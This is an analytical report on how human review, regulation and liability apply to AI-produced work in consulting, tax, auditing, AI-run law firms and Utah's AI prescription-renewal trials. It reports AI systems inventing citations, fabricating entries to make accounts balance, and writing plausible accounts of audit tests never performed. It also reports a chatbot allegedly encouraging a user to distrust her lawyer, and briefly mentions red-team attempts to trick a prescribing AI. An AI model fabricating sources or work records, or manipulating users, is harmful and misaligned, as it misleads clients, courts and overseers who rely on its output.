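Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar failure. In May 2025 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan for staffing its health service, for which it had paid Deloitte C$1.6 million. That November the local news outlet The Independent found that some of the research papers cited in the plan did not exist (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*). Fortune (2025) reported that the plan used made-up papers to support its cost-effectiveness analysis and credited real researchers with work they had not done. These errors were potentially more serious than the Australian ones, because a government could base spending on a cost-effectiveness estimate.

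Deloitte acknowledged the errors but stood by the plan. Much less is known about who reviewed the citations here than in the Australian case. The provincial accounting regulator opened an investigation after a resident complained, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. But FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group, carried a report in 2026 that the regulator would not investigate.

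Neither report was an audit of a company's accounts, so the rules that require a second partner to approve such an audit did not apply. Deloitte did the Australian work under a government contract for management advice, although the contract called it an "independent assurance review". A client who sees an audit firm's name on the cover may well assume that the report has gone through an audit firm's checks.

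Both reports were also public, so an academic and a journalist could read them. Most consulting reports go to one client and are not published. Audit working papers are confidential too, so outsiders would learn of an invented source in an audit file only if it got past the firm's reviewers and an inspector happened to choose that file. The lack of a similar scandal in auditing is therefore only weak evidence that auditors check AI output better than consultants do.

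### Tax returns and bookkeeping

Small practices do a lot of work that the quality control standards do not cover. An American who prepares tax returns for pay needs an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) but no federal licence. The IRS tried to require an exam, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it had no power to do so. A few states have their own requirements.

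Lawyers, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) must follow Treasury rules called Circular 230 when they represent taxpayers. Much like Rule 5.1 for lawyers, these rules require whoever has the main responsibility for a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures for following them. However, the IRS can discipline that manager only if someone at the firm shows a pattern of violations and the manager's own failure to prevent or correct it was wilful, reckless or grossly incompetent. Under Rule 5.1, a law firm's managing partner can be in breach before anything goes wrong.

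This duty adds nothing in a one-person practice, for the same reason that Rule 5.1 does not. Under another part of Circular 230, which could matter more, a practitioner who relies on someone else's work is presumed diligent if she took reasonable care in hiring, training, supervising and evaluating that person. An accountant who relied on an AI system would have trouble claiming this protection, because the system is not a person. Circular 230 does not apply to a company that sells AI-prepared returns without employing any of these licensed practitioners.

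The IRS's computers compare each tax return with what employers, banks and brokers have reported, a check that legal briefs do not get. If an AI system leaves out a salary, the taxpayer will probably receive a letter. The comparison cannot show whether a claimed business trip took place, and IRS staff audit well under 1% of individual returns. Errors that cost the client money are the least likely to surface. If the software misses a deduction, the IRS has no reason to object, and the client does not know that anything is wrong.

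In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that only two of the 19 paid tax preparers its investigators visited undercover calculated the correct refund. The sample was tiny, but an AI-run service would not need to be very accurate to do better.

A solo preparer who misunderstands a deduction might get 40 of her 400 returns wrong, while an AI-run service with 400,000 customers could make the same mistake on 40,000. The service could also search its records for every affected return and offer to correct them all, which the solo preparer would struggle to do. Whether the company does so will depend on what it stands to lose. The customers still owe any unpaid tax, with interest.

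Bookkeepers need no licence either, but the cash in their books has to agree with the bank statement. This check catches missing and invented payments, but not a payment in the wrong category, such as a personal holiday recorded as a business expense. An AI system can also make the totals agree by adding an entry that has no basis. If the business never has an audit, the first person to examine the books closely may be a lender, a buyer or a tax inspector.

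Invented citations also appear in tax litigation. In Thomas v. Commissioner, a 2024 US Tax Court case, a lawyer filed a memorandum that cited nonexistent cases. A paralegal had prepared it, and the lawyer had not reviewed it. The court struck the memorandum but imposed no fine, partly because the client might otherwise have had nobody to represent him. Most people who bring cases to that court have no lawyer. In Harber v. HMRC, a British tax tribunal found in 2023 that a woman representing herself had relied on nine invented decisions.

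### Safer, or only better documented

Serious deficiencies in an audit can get past a compulsory second reader. The PCAOB found them in 26% of the Big Four audits it examined in its 2022 and 2023 inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Each of those audits should already have passed an engagement quality review. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits may have been lower. The figure also excludes problems that reviewers corrected, so it doesn't measure how many they catch.

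A serious deficiency means the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. A firm can therefore improve its score by doing better work or, up to a point, by keeping better records of the work it already does.

The rate fell to 20% in the 2024 inspections and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 28% to 5% in one year. George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer who wrote the post, puts the odds of the Ernst & Young result occurring by chance at one in 6,000. According to his footnote, Claude did the calculation and he checked it. He suspects the regulator has become more lenient, since the SEC has replaced almost the whole board and cut its budget, but he admits this is speculation. Ernst & Young credits simpler, more standardised audits and better training. Generative AI is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because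 the firm introduced its latest AI tools after those audits. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the industry's Center for Audit Quality, welcomes the progress but warns that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

Better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from countries that used to keep the PCAOB's inspectors out. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared American-listed companies' foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Inspection probably changed the work itself, because auditors could have made their files look better without reporting more problems.

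Inspectors rely heavily on working papers as evidence that somebody tested a transaction or questioned an estimate. AI could make that evidence less reliable. Writing up a test that nobody performed used to take some effort and a willingness to lie, but a generative AI system can now produce a plausible account of one in seconds, perhaps without the auditor realising that it is false. Inspectors can still go back to the invoices and repeat a sample of the tests, and they will probably need to do so more often.

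The PCAOB's chairman wants inspections to concentrate on firms' quality control systems. The FRC is also putting more weight on systems, with narrower inspections for the smallest firms it supervises. Inspecting a system can reveal a weakness that affects hundreds of audits. But the FRC's 2025 review found six firms that had procedures for approving software and no formal way of knowing whether the software improved their audits. An inspector who mainly reads about procedures could miss that gap.

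Inspection can also drive small practices out of the market. More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Congress created the PCAOB in 2002. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that the firms that left had been worse than those that stayed, and that the clients they left behind got better audits from their new auditors. Those clients were listed companies, which could afford to switch. If regulators inspected tax returns or legal briefs the same way, some careless practitioners would probably leave, but some of their clients might turn to a chatbot instead of a better accountant or lawyer.

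## Law firms and chatbots whose legal work is done by AI

Someone who takes a legal problem to a chatbot usually gives up the protection of a lawyer's licence and insurance. England now has law firms that offer this protection at closer to a chatbot's price, because software does most of the legal work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed the first such firm, Garfield.Law, in March 2025 and announced the decision that May.

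### Garfield.Law

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built Garfield to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A user uploads the unpaid invoice and the contract, if there is one. The system checks whether the claim is too old to bring and whether the debtor is solvent, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can start the claim, answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial, but it cannot argue the case in court.

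The SRA described the main safeguards when it announced the licence. The system cannot propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before taking each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces and for anything that goes wrong. Like every regulated firm, Garfield must carry insurance.

The ban on proposing case law prevents the error that led to most of the sanctions orders described earlier. It restricts Garfield little, because a claim for an unpaid invoice seldom depends on precedent. But software can also misstate a statute or a deadline. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) mentions that a London court reprimanded the large firm Pinsent Masons over AI-drafted letters that twice misquoted insolvency legislation.

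Client approval catches factual errors well but legal errors poorly. The plumber knows when he finished the job, so he will notice if the letter gives the wrong month. He needed a law firm to handle the court's rules, and he probably can't tell whether the letter meets them.

Because Garfield must carry insurance, its clients are in a better position than clients of the many American solo practitioners who have none. The SRA also sets minimum terms for the policy. Insurers may add only the exclusions on the SRA's list, and AI has not been one of them, so a policy with Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion would not meet the requirement.

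### Philip Young's overlapping roles

An English law firm must name someone to make sure it follows the professional rules and someone to do the same for its finances. One person can hold both posts. In June 2026, the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* still listed Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. He is also the chief executive and has reviewed the system's output himself.

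Young both reviews Garfield's work and serves as its head of legal practice. This is lawful and common in small firms, but it removes a check. If the reviews became careless, the head of legal practice would have to correct the problem and report any serious breach to the regulator. Young would then be reporting on his own reviews, at a company he co-founded and runs.

The SRA has recognised the general problem. Armstrong's *Strengthening effective oversight* explains a new rule under which anyone who can make a firm's significant management decisions alone may not hold either compliance post if the firm's turnover exceeds £600,000 or it holds more than £2 million of clients' money. There are some exemptions for firms with a single owner-manager. The SRA will phase in the rule from January 2027, and about 1,660 firms may have to make changes, according to Legal Futures' *LSB approves separation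 of compliance and management roles*.

Garfield is probably too small for the rule to apply. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that one client paid about £400 in fees to take her case from the first letter to trial. At that rate, the roughly 600 claims started by June 2026 would have brought in about £240,000, not counting income from law firms that use the platform. Young may also share control with Long or the firm's investors, in which case the rule would not affect him whatever the firm's size.

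Turnover is a poor measure of risk for this kind of firm. A conventional practice that earns £600,000 might handle a few hundred matters a year. A service that earns £40 per claim could handle 15,000 claims before reaching the threshold.

### Who reads the documents

At launch, Young told the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, that he was personally checking all outputs. The magazine noted that this would not be viable if the system became widely used. He planned to watch live claims until he was confident and then move to what he called a "risk-based sampling approach". He was still reviewing all the output in the summer of 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Garfield Law*.

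Garfield's language model drafts documents under the overall control of a conventional rule-based program. Young said in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, that a lawyer still checked each document the model drafted before Garfield issued it. Young said lawyers comparatively rarely needed to change anything, and that human review might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

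He may be right. In several of the medical trials, doctors who used AI did not clearly beat the AI alone, and a tired solicitor could easily make a correct letter worse. But a low rate of corrections could mean either that the drafts are good or that the reviewer has stopped looking closely. Garfield could find out by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as researchers do.

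In the firm's best-known case, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court in London in May 2026. The defendant had a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim, which the judge dismissed. Garfield prepared the court papers, including four witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Young asked a set of chambers he knew for suitable names, and a junior barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at the three-hour hearing.

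Canadian Lawyer reported that Garfield prepared the documents without any human lawyer. That conflicts with what Young had told Thomas a few weeks earlier. Perhaps no lawyer drafted the documents, but one read them before they went out.

A single win is weak evidence of quality, since Taquidir may have had the better case, but it does show that the papers held up against an opponent with every reason to attack them. The witness statements deserve the most attention because the dispute depended on an oral agreement. If an AI system makes a witness's memory sound more certain than it is, checking a database can't reveal the change, so the witness has to notice it and object.

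By Garfield's own count, clients had started more than 600 claims by June 2026, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000. The £500,000 figure does not separate money clients received from disputes that ended some other way. Young said at launch that the firm could track the quality of its results mathematically, but it does not seem to have published an error rate or the number of complaints.

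According to the Law Gazette, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, but these covered the whole profession, not just firms whose legal work is done by AI.

### How many claims one solicitor can supervise

Garfield's 600 claims over 13 months come to about 11 a week, few enough for one person to read. The illustration below shows what would happen if the number grew. It assumes that a solicitor spends 30 hours a week on review for 46 weeks a year, and that each claim has four documents that take ten minutes each to review properly, or 40 minutes in total. Garfield has not published its own review times.

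| Claims a year | Minutes per claim if one solicitor reads everything | Solicitors needed at 40 minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 138 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 41 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 1.7 | 24 |

One solicitor can therefore properly review about 2,000 claims a year. Legal Futures reported that Garfield's team had four solicitors and a barrister at launch, so the firm might manage 10,000 a year if all five did little else.

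Garfield's prices limit how much its solicitors can review more than its staffing does. If a reviewing solicitor costs £60 an hour, the £2 reminder pays for two minutes of review and the £7.50 letter for seven and a half, with nothing left for software or rent. A £400 case that goes to trial pays for plenty of review. Garfield can afford to read the early letters closely only if the later stages subsidise them, but most disputes settle early.

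Reviewing a sample costs less than reviewing every claim. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 claims, 1% of which contain a serious error, and a solicitor reviews a random 5% before anything goes out. She reads 500 claims in about 333 hours. If she catches every error in them, she will on average protect five of the 100 affected clients. The other 95 get no benefit from her review unless she works out what the errors have in common.

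If the errors do share a cause, such as a miscalculated deadline, sampling works much better, because she has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example and the firm can then correct the rest. The chance falls to 39% for a fault that affects only one claim in 1,000. Choosing claims the firm thinks are riskier, such as those with a counterclaim, would improve the odds if the firm is right.

A solo practitioner cannot do anything similar. She might handle 100 matters a year, too few to reveal a mistake she makes once in 100. She may also forget to check a limitation period on a busy day, while the platform checks it every time. A well-run platform could therefore check for routine errors like this more consistently than a solo office does.

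The named solicitor still cannot know what happened in each of thousands of matters. She can be answerable for them all in that the regulator may discipline her and an insurer will pay the client, but her supervision is closer to a managing partner's oversight of a firm than to a partner's review of an associate's brief. The difference is tolerable when the usual loss is a few hundred pounds, but it would be much less tolerable for someone facing eviction, and low-value housing disrepair claims are among the areas Young has considered covering next.

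The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published in August, calls for "appropriate human oversight" and a proportionate, risk-based approach. It does not require a solicitor to read every document, so checking a sample may be enough. It also notes that AI has no separate legal personality, so a solicitor cannot pass responsibility to the software.

### LawFairy and other new English firms

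In February 2026 LawFairy (2026) announced that the SRA had authorised it as a law firm. Its founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer, spent years coding immigration law into a system of fixed rules, so that the same facts always produce the same answer. Generative AI helps with the interface but does not determine the legal conclusions. A customer pays £149 for a report explaining which visa or nationality route fits and why.

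According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says the system needs no ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others tested it thousands of times. That is a reasonable argument for the calculations, which will work the same way for every customer, but it is less convincing for the law, because immigration rules change often and somebody has to update the code. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, worries about cases where the facts trigger an exception that the rules do not capture. LawFairy says its system flags matters of judgement, such as an applicant's credibility, for a person to consider.

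LawFairy's first completed consumer case suggests why a solicitor's involvement matters. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss man who had applied under the wrong visa category on an adviser's recommendation. LawFairy's report identified the right one, and a solicitor at another firm then found further unresolved issues before the application succeeded in September. LawFairy had 12 law firms on its referral panel by November, but customers pay separately for a solicitor, so those with the least money are the most likely to stop at the £149 report.

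Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026, has a solicitor check everything before it leaves the firm, its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says in Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). The firm charges £295 to review a document of up to ten pages, which would pay for almost five hours of a solicitor's time at £60 an hour. It can therefore afford checks that a £7.50 fee for a letter would not cover.

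In the firm's own test, the AI found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document. Legal Futures does not give the number of false alarms, and a test on one document cannot show how the system handles others. Fitzgerald also says there is "no room" for hallucinations because the system draws only on trusted sources. The research tools that Das and colleagues tested also drew on real legal texts, but they still produced unsupported claims.

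Investors seem to expect more such firms. Alecto, which handles property transactions, raised £15 million (Rose, 2026, *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*). Another start-up worked with more than 150 commercial clients in its first six months (Rose, 2026, *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*). A European firm, whose AI agents do most of the preparation, plans to apply for an English licence next year (Hilborne, 2026, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*). The risks rise as the work involves more money, because a mistake in buying a house can cost far more than an unpaid invoice.

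### Arizona and Utah

Long could not own part of a law firm in most American states, because he is not a lawyer. England has allowed outside ownership for more than a decade through licensed firms called alternative business structures. Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 in 2021 and adopted a similar system under the same name.

An Arizona law firm with outside owners must appoint a compliance lawyer, who makes sure that the business and its owners follow the rules. As in England, the compliance lawyer has no duty to read each document. The lawyers who work on each matter keep their own duties, including supervision under Rules 5.1 and 5.3. Eudia, which sells AI software to companies' legal departments, opened a firm called Eudia Counsel under Arizona's outside-ownership rules in 2025. In such a firm, the practising lawyers supervise the software's work.

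In 2020 Utah opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, a scheme that suspends certain rules for a named company on agreed conditions. The state has since used the same approach to test AI prescribing. The legal scheme can admit companies with outside owners, services that use trained nonlawyers and even software with no lawyer involved, which it treats as high risk. Participants must report data, including complaints, to the office that runs the scheme. One participant, Rasa, helps people clear their criminal records, using software to check eligibility alongside help from lawyers and other staff. In 2024 the state's supreme court narrowed the scheme to focus on people in Utah who could not otherwise get legal help.

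Utah's reporting requirement is useful because the office can see a pattern when many customers complain about the same software, rather than depending on one solicitor's reading of one file. The office will still miss errors that customers never notice.

Elsewhere, investors usually fund a technology company that sells services to a separate, lawyer-owned firm. The lawyers are responsible for the work, but the technology company controls the system that produces it. A lawyer who wants more time to check the drafts may have to negotiate with the technology company, which the firm cannot operate without.

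How the work reaches a lawyer matters as much as who owns the firm. Covenant, which reviews documents for private investors, has its AI read them first. Its founder, Jen Berrent, says in Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* that lawyers can go to the original text of anything the system has flagged and decide for themselves. This saves a great deal of time, but lawyers who open only the flagged documents can correct false alarms without catching issues the AI missed in the others. A firm that works this way should also have lawyers read a few documents in which the AI found nothing.

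### Chatbots with no law firm behind them

Most people who get legal help from AI probably ask a general chatbot rather than use any of these firms. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training did so and won a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter (Rose, 2026, *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*). Self-represented litigants also account for well over half of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Neither fact shows how often chatbots help. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports a review's finding that AI in the justice system is judged by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people deal with their problems.

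American states forbid practising law without a licence, but what counts as practice is unclear. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed a nonlawyer to publish a book on avoiding probate, because the book gave everyone the same general advice. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned a program that helped customers fill in legal forms. The Texas legislature promptly changed the law to permit such software, and an appeals court lifted the ban. The argument that protected the book is harder to make for a chatbot, because a chatbot answers questions about the user's own case.

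The US Federal Trade Commission avoided this question when it acted against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the commission accused the company of deceiving customers, alleging that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to assess the quality of its legal work. An order finalised in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service works like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

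DoNotPay can therefore keep selling legal help without a lawyer, provided it describes the service honestly. The order gives the company a reason to test the product if it wants to make bold claims, but it can avoid that expense by making modest ones. Companies that offer general chatbots already do this when their terms tell users not to rely on the chatbot for legal advice.

Private suits have had trouble getting past the early stages in court. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

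In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over a woman who had settled a claim for disability benefits. According to the insurer, ChatGPT encouraged her to distrust her lawyer, whom she dismissed, and then helped her produce dozens of filings to try to reopen the case. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abusing the court process. It seeks $300,000 for the cost of responding and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

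The insurer's legal bills are the kind of injury that MillerKing lacked. Causation is harder to show, because the woman chose to file the papers and people reopened hopeless cases long before chatbots existed. It is also odd to use a licensing rule meant to protect clients from bad advice to compensate the client's opponent.

If courts accepted Nippon's argument, AI developers would become gatekeepers of the kind Kraakman described. OpenAI has far more to lose than a small company like DoNotPay, and it could run a citation search before showing a user a brief. The search would cost little and catch most invented cases, but it would not have told the woman that her settlement was final and that she should stop. A developer worried about liability might find it easier to refuse legal questions altogether, which would have left the student in Oxford without help.

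## Medicine: Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Unlike England, where AI law firms work within the ordinary rules for solicitors, Utah has suspended some of its medical rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions. State law otherwise reserves this task for licensed clinicians. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York start-up with a free medical chatbot. The trial began in December 2025 and was the first of its kind in the country, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

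Doctronic's trial runs in a regulatory sandbox for AI, which is separate from the state's sandbox for legal services. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive state rules for a named company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which also disciplines doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, both agencies and the company signed it in October 2025.

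### How a renewal works

A patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, in case a clinician has since changed the dose. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

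Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI did not clear. The state says its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. But a free visit uses a doctor's time, so Doctronic would presumably save money if its AI escalated less.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The signed agreement lists 192 permitted drugs. These include the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, so Axios's report that painkillers were excluded can only mean opioids and similar drugs. Many of the others are vitamins, antihistamines and laxatives. The list also includes antidepressants, steroids and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

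### Which rules Utah suspended

The Division promised not to treat Doctronic's AI as practising without a licence. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Privacy law still applies in full, and an injured patient can still sue.

Under one clause, the Division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if the doctor's only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber, with no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

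The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an accountable practitioner behind every order and calls the licensing standards for these practitioners "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement. Once doctors stop reviewing every case, most renewals will carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at them, and the agreement rules out discipline in that situation. In Wadsworth, by contrast, a lawyer was fined $1,000 because her signature went on motions she had never seen.

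A doctor who reviews a renewal may fall outside the clause's protection, because they have done more than lend their name. The clause therefore makes reviewing a case professionally riskier than not reviewing it, although it is reasonable to hold reviewers to their usual standards.

### From every renewal to a sample

The agreement has three phases. In the first, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the order and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

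Accounts of how long the first phase lasts conflict. Medical Economics and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement sets the limit at 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 patients in the second phase. The state later changed the rule to one closer to those reports. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

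The change makes the first phase a much better test. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If patients had spread evenly across the list, only about seven of the first 250 would have been taking one of them. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one in every 100 such patients, doctors reviewing seven cases would have a 7% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, while doctors reviewing 250 would have a 92% chance. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can renew every drug on the list without prior approval.

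Monthly sampling in the third phase has the same limits as it would at Garfield. It could reveal a recurring fault but would protect few individual patients. A patient with a 30-day supply might finish the pills before a doctor reviewed the order.

### The first five months

In data from the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new lab tests. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. About 69% of the escalations were justified.

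At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 180 of 250 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 16 of those recommendations. The AI would escalate the other 70 requests, about 22 of them unnecessarily. Unnecessary escalations take time but are fairly safe. The 16 disagreements matter more because, in the second phase, those orders would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

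The disagreements may not have been serious. In an update about three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic had rated those so far as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

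But Doctronic employs or contracts with the reviewing doctors, and it supplied the risk ratings. The experiments on doctors suggest that seeing the AI's recommendation first may influence even a reviewer with no wish to please the company. Still, the 9% disagreement rate shows that the reviewers were not approving everything.

The AI and a doctor can also agree and both be wrong. A doctor working from the same questionnaire as the AI will miss the same things, such as failing kidneys that the patient doesn't know about. Nobody seems to have published how often two doctors would agree on these cases. The AI's 91% agreement rate would be excellent if two doctors agreed 92% of the time, but rather poor if they agreed 99%. Following patients for several months and comparing them with people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way would test accuracy better than either agreement rate.

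The only outside test described in the office's update was a third-party red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It found potential weaknesses when users tried to trick the AI. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and said that hard stops prevent the AI from authorising controlled drugs. Red-teaming is useful for a system that relies on photographs and patients' own answers, but it doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong about honest patients.

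The state has since added outside evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says independent auditing firms and academic health organisations review anonymised decision logs and stress-test the safeguards. This could remove the company's influence over whose decision is judged correct, particularly if the evaluators judge each case before they see the AI's answer. The evaluators would still depend on what the patient told the AI, because a log can't show that a patient's answer was false.

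### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the trial immediately. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Yet Doctronic had promised, in the proposal that forms part of the agreement, to share its performance results with the state medical board.

The board argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without those checks could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

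The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the two agencies wrote that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI had to make the checks the board listed. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had not gone through a public meeting.

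The reply was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, similarly describes a system that prescribes "without physician involvement", which was planned but had not yet begun. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to automate renewals soon. It also reported that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the programme was a doctor.

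In a memo two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) took missing information more seriously. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their blood pressure, kidney function or new diagnoses. The office accepted that such information matters most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have, but decided against requiring access to their medical records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them would have no records to retrieve or would find the requirement hard to meet.

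The memo also argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board implied. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at any of them, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed. Delay also has risks, and the memo included an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed.

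These are fair points. But the memo also described the permitted list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, then proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs on it. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill, limiting the first supply to 30 days, and having them see a doctor after about 90 days. If Doctronic follows all these proposals, a patient on a blood thinner may be checked more regularly than one whose doctor approves refills from a queue.

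The board got some changes, though not the suspension it wanted. Its members and pharmacists had publicly criticised the inclusion of flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The office has now removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in a headache remedy, leaving 190 drugs. The board also has a working group that meets the office regularly to discuss proposed trials.

### First prescriptions and other trials

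Utah's second AI prescribing company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Its AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy.

In October 2026 the state went further and announced that an AI system from Nolla Health could issue initial prescriptions. The system prescribes only creams and other topical drugs, for adults with mild to moderate acne. It uses facial photographs and the patient's answers to choose from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that prices start at $4.99 a month.

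Before any renewal, a clinician has already decided that the patient needed the drug. First prescriptions lack that check, so Nolla's AI must also make the diagnosis. Starting with acne keeps the stakes low, and the system must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has a severe case.

The later agreements set firmer tests than Doctronic's did.

| Trial | Doctor reviews before the order is sent | Doctor reviews every order afterwards | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
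|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | At least 95% |

The Legion figures come from a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would be too low to pass either of the other companies' tests, although the companies may count disagreements differently. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but this figure has the same weakness as Doctronic's.

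In Nolla's first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This is unusual, since a solo dermatologist has no second reviewer and few clinics would pay for one to check an acne cream. The requirement could also let the state measure how often two doctors agree with each other, the comparison missing from Doctronic's results, but the office would have to ensure that neither doctor sees the other's decision.

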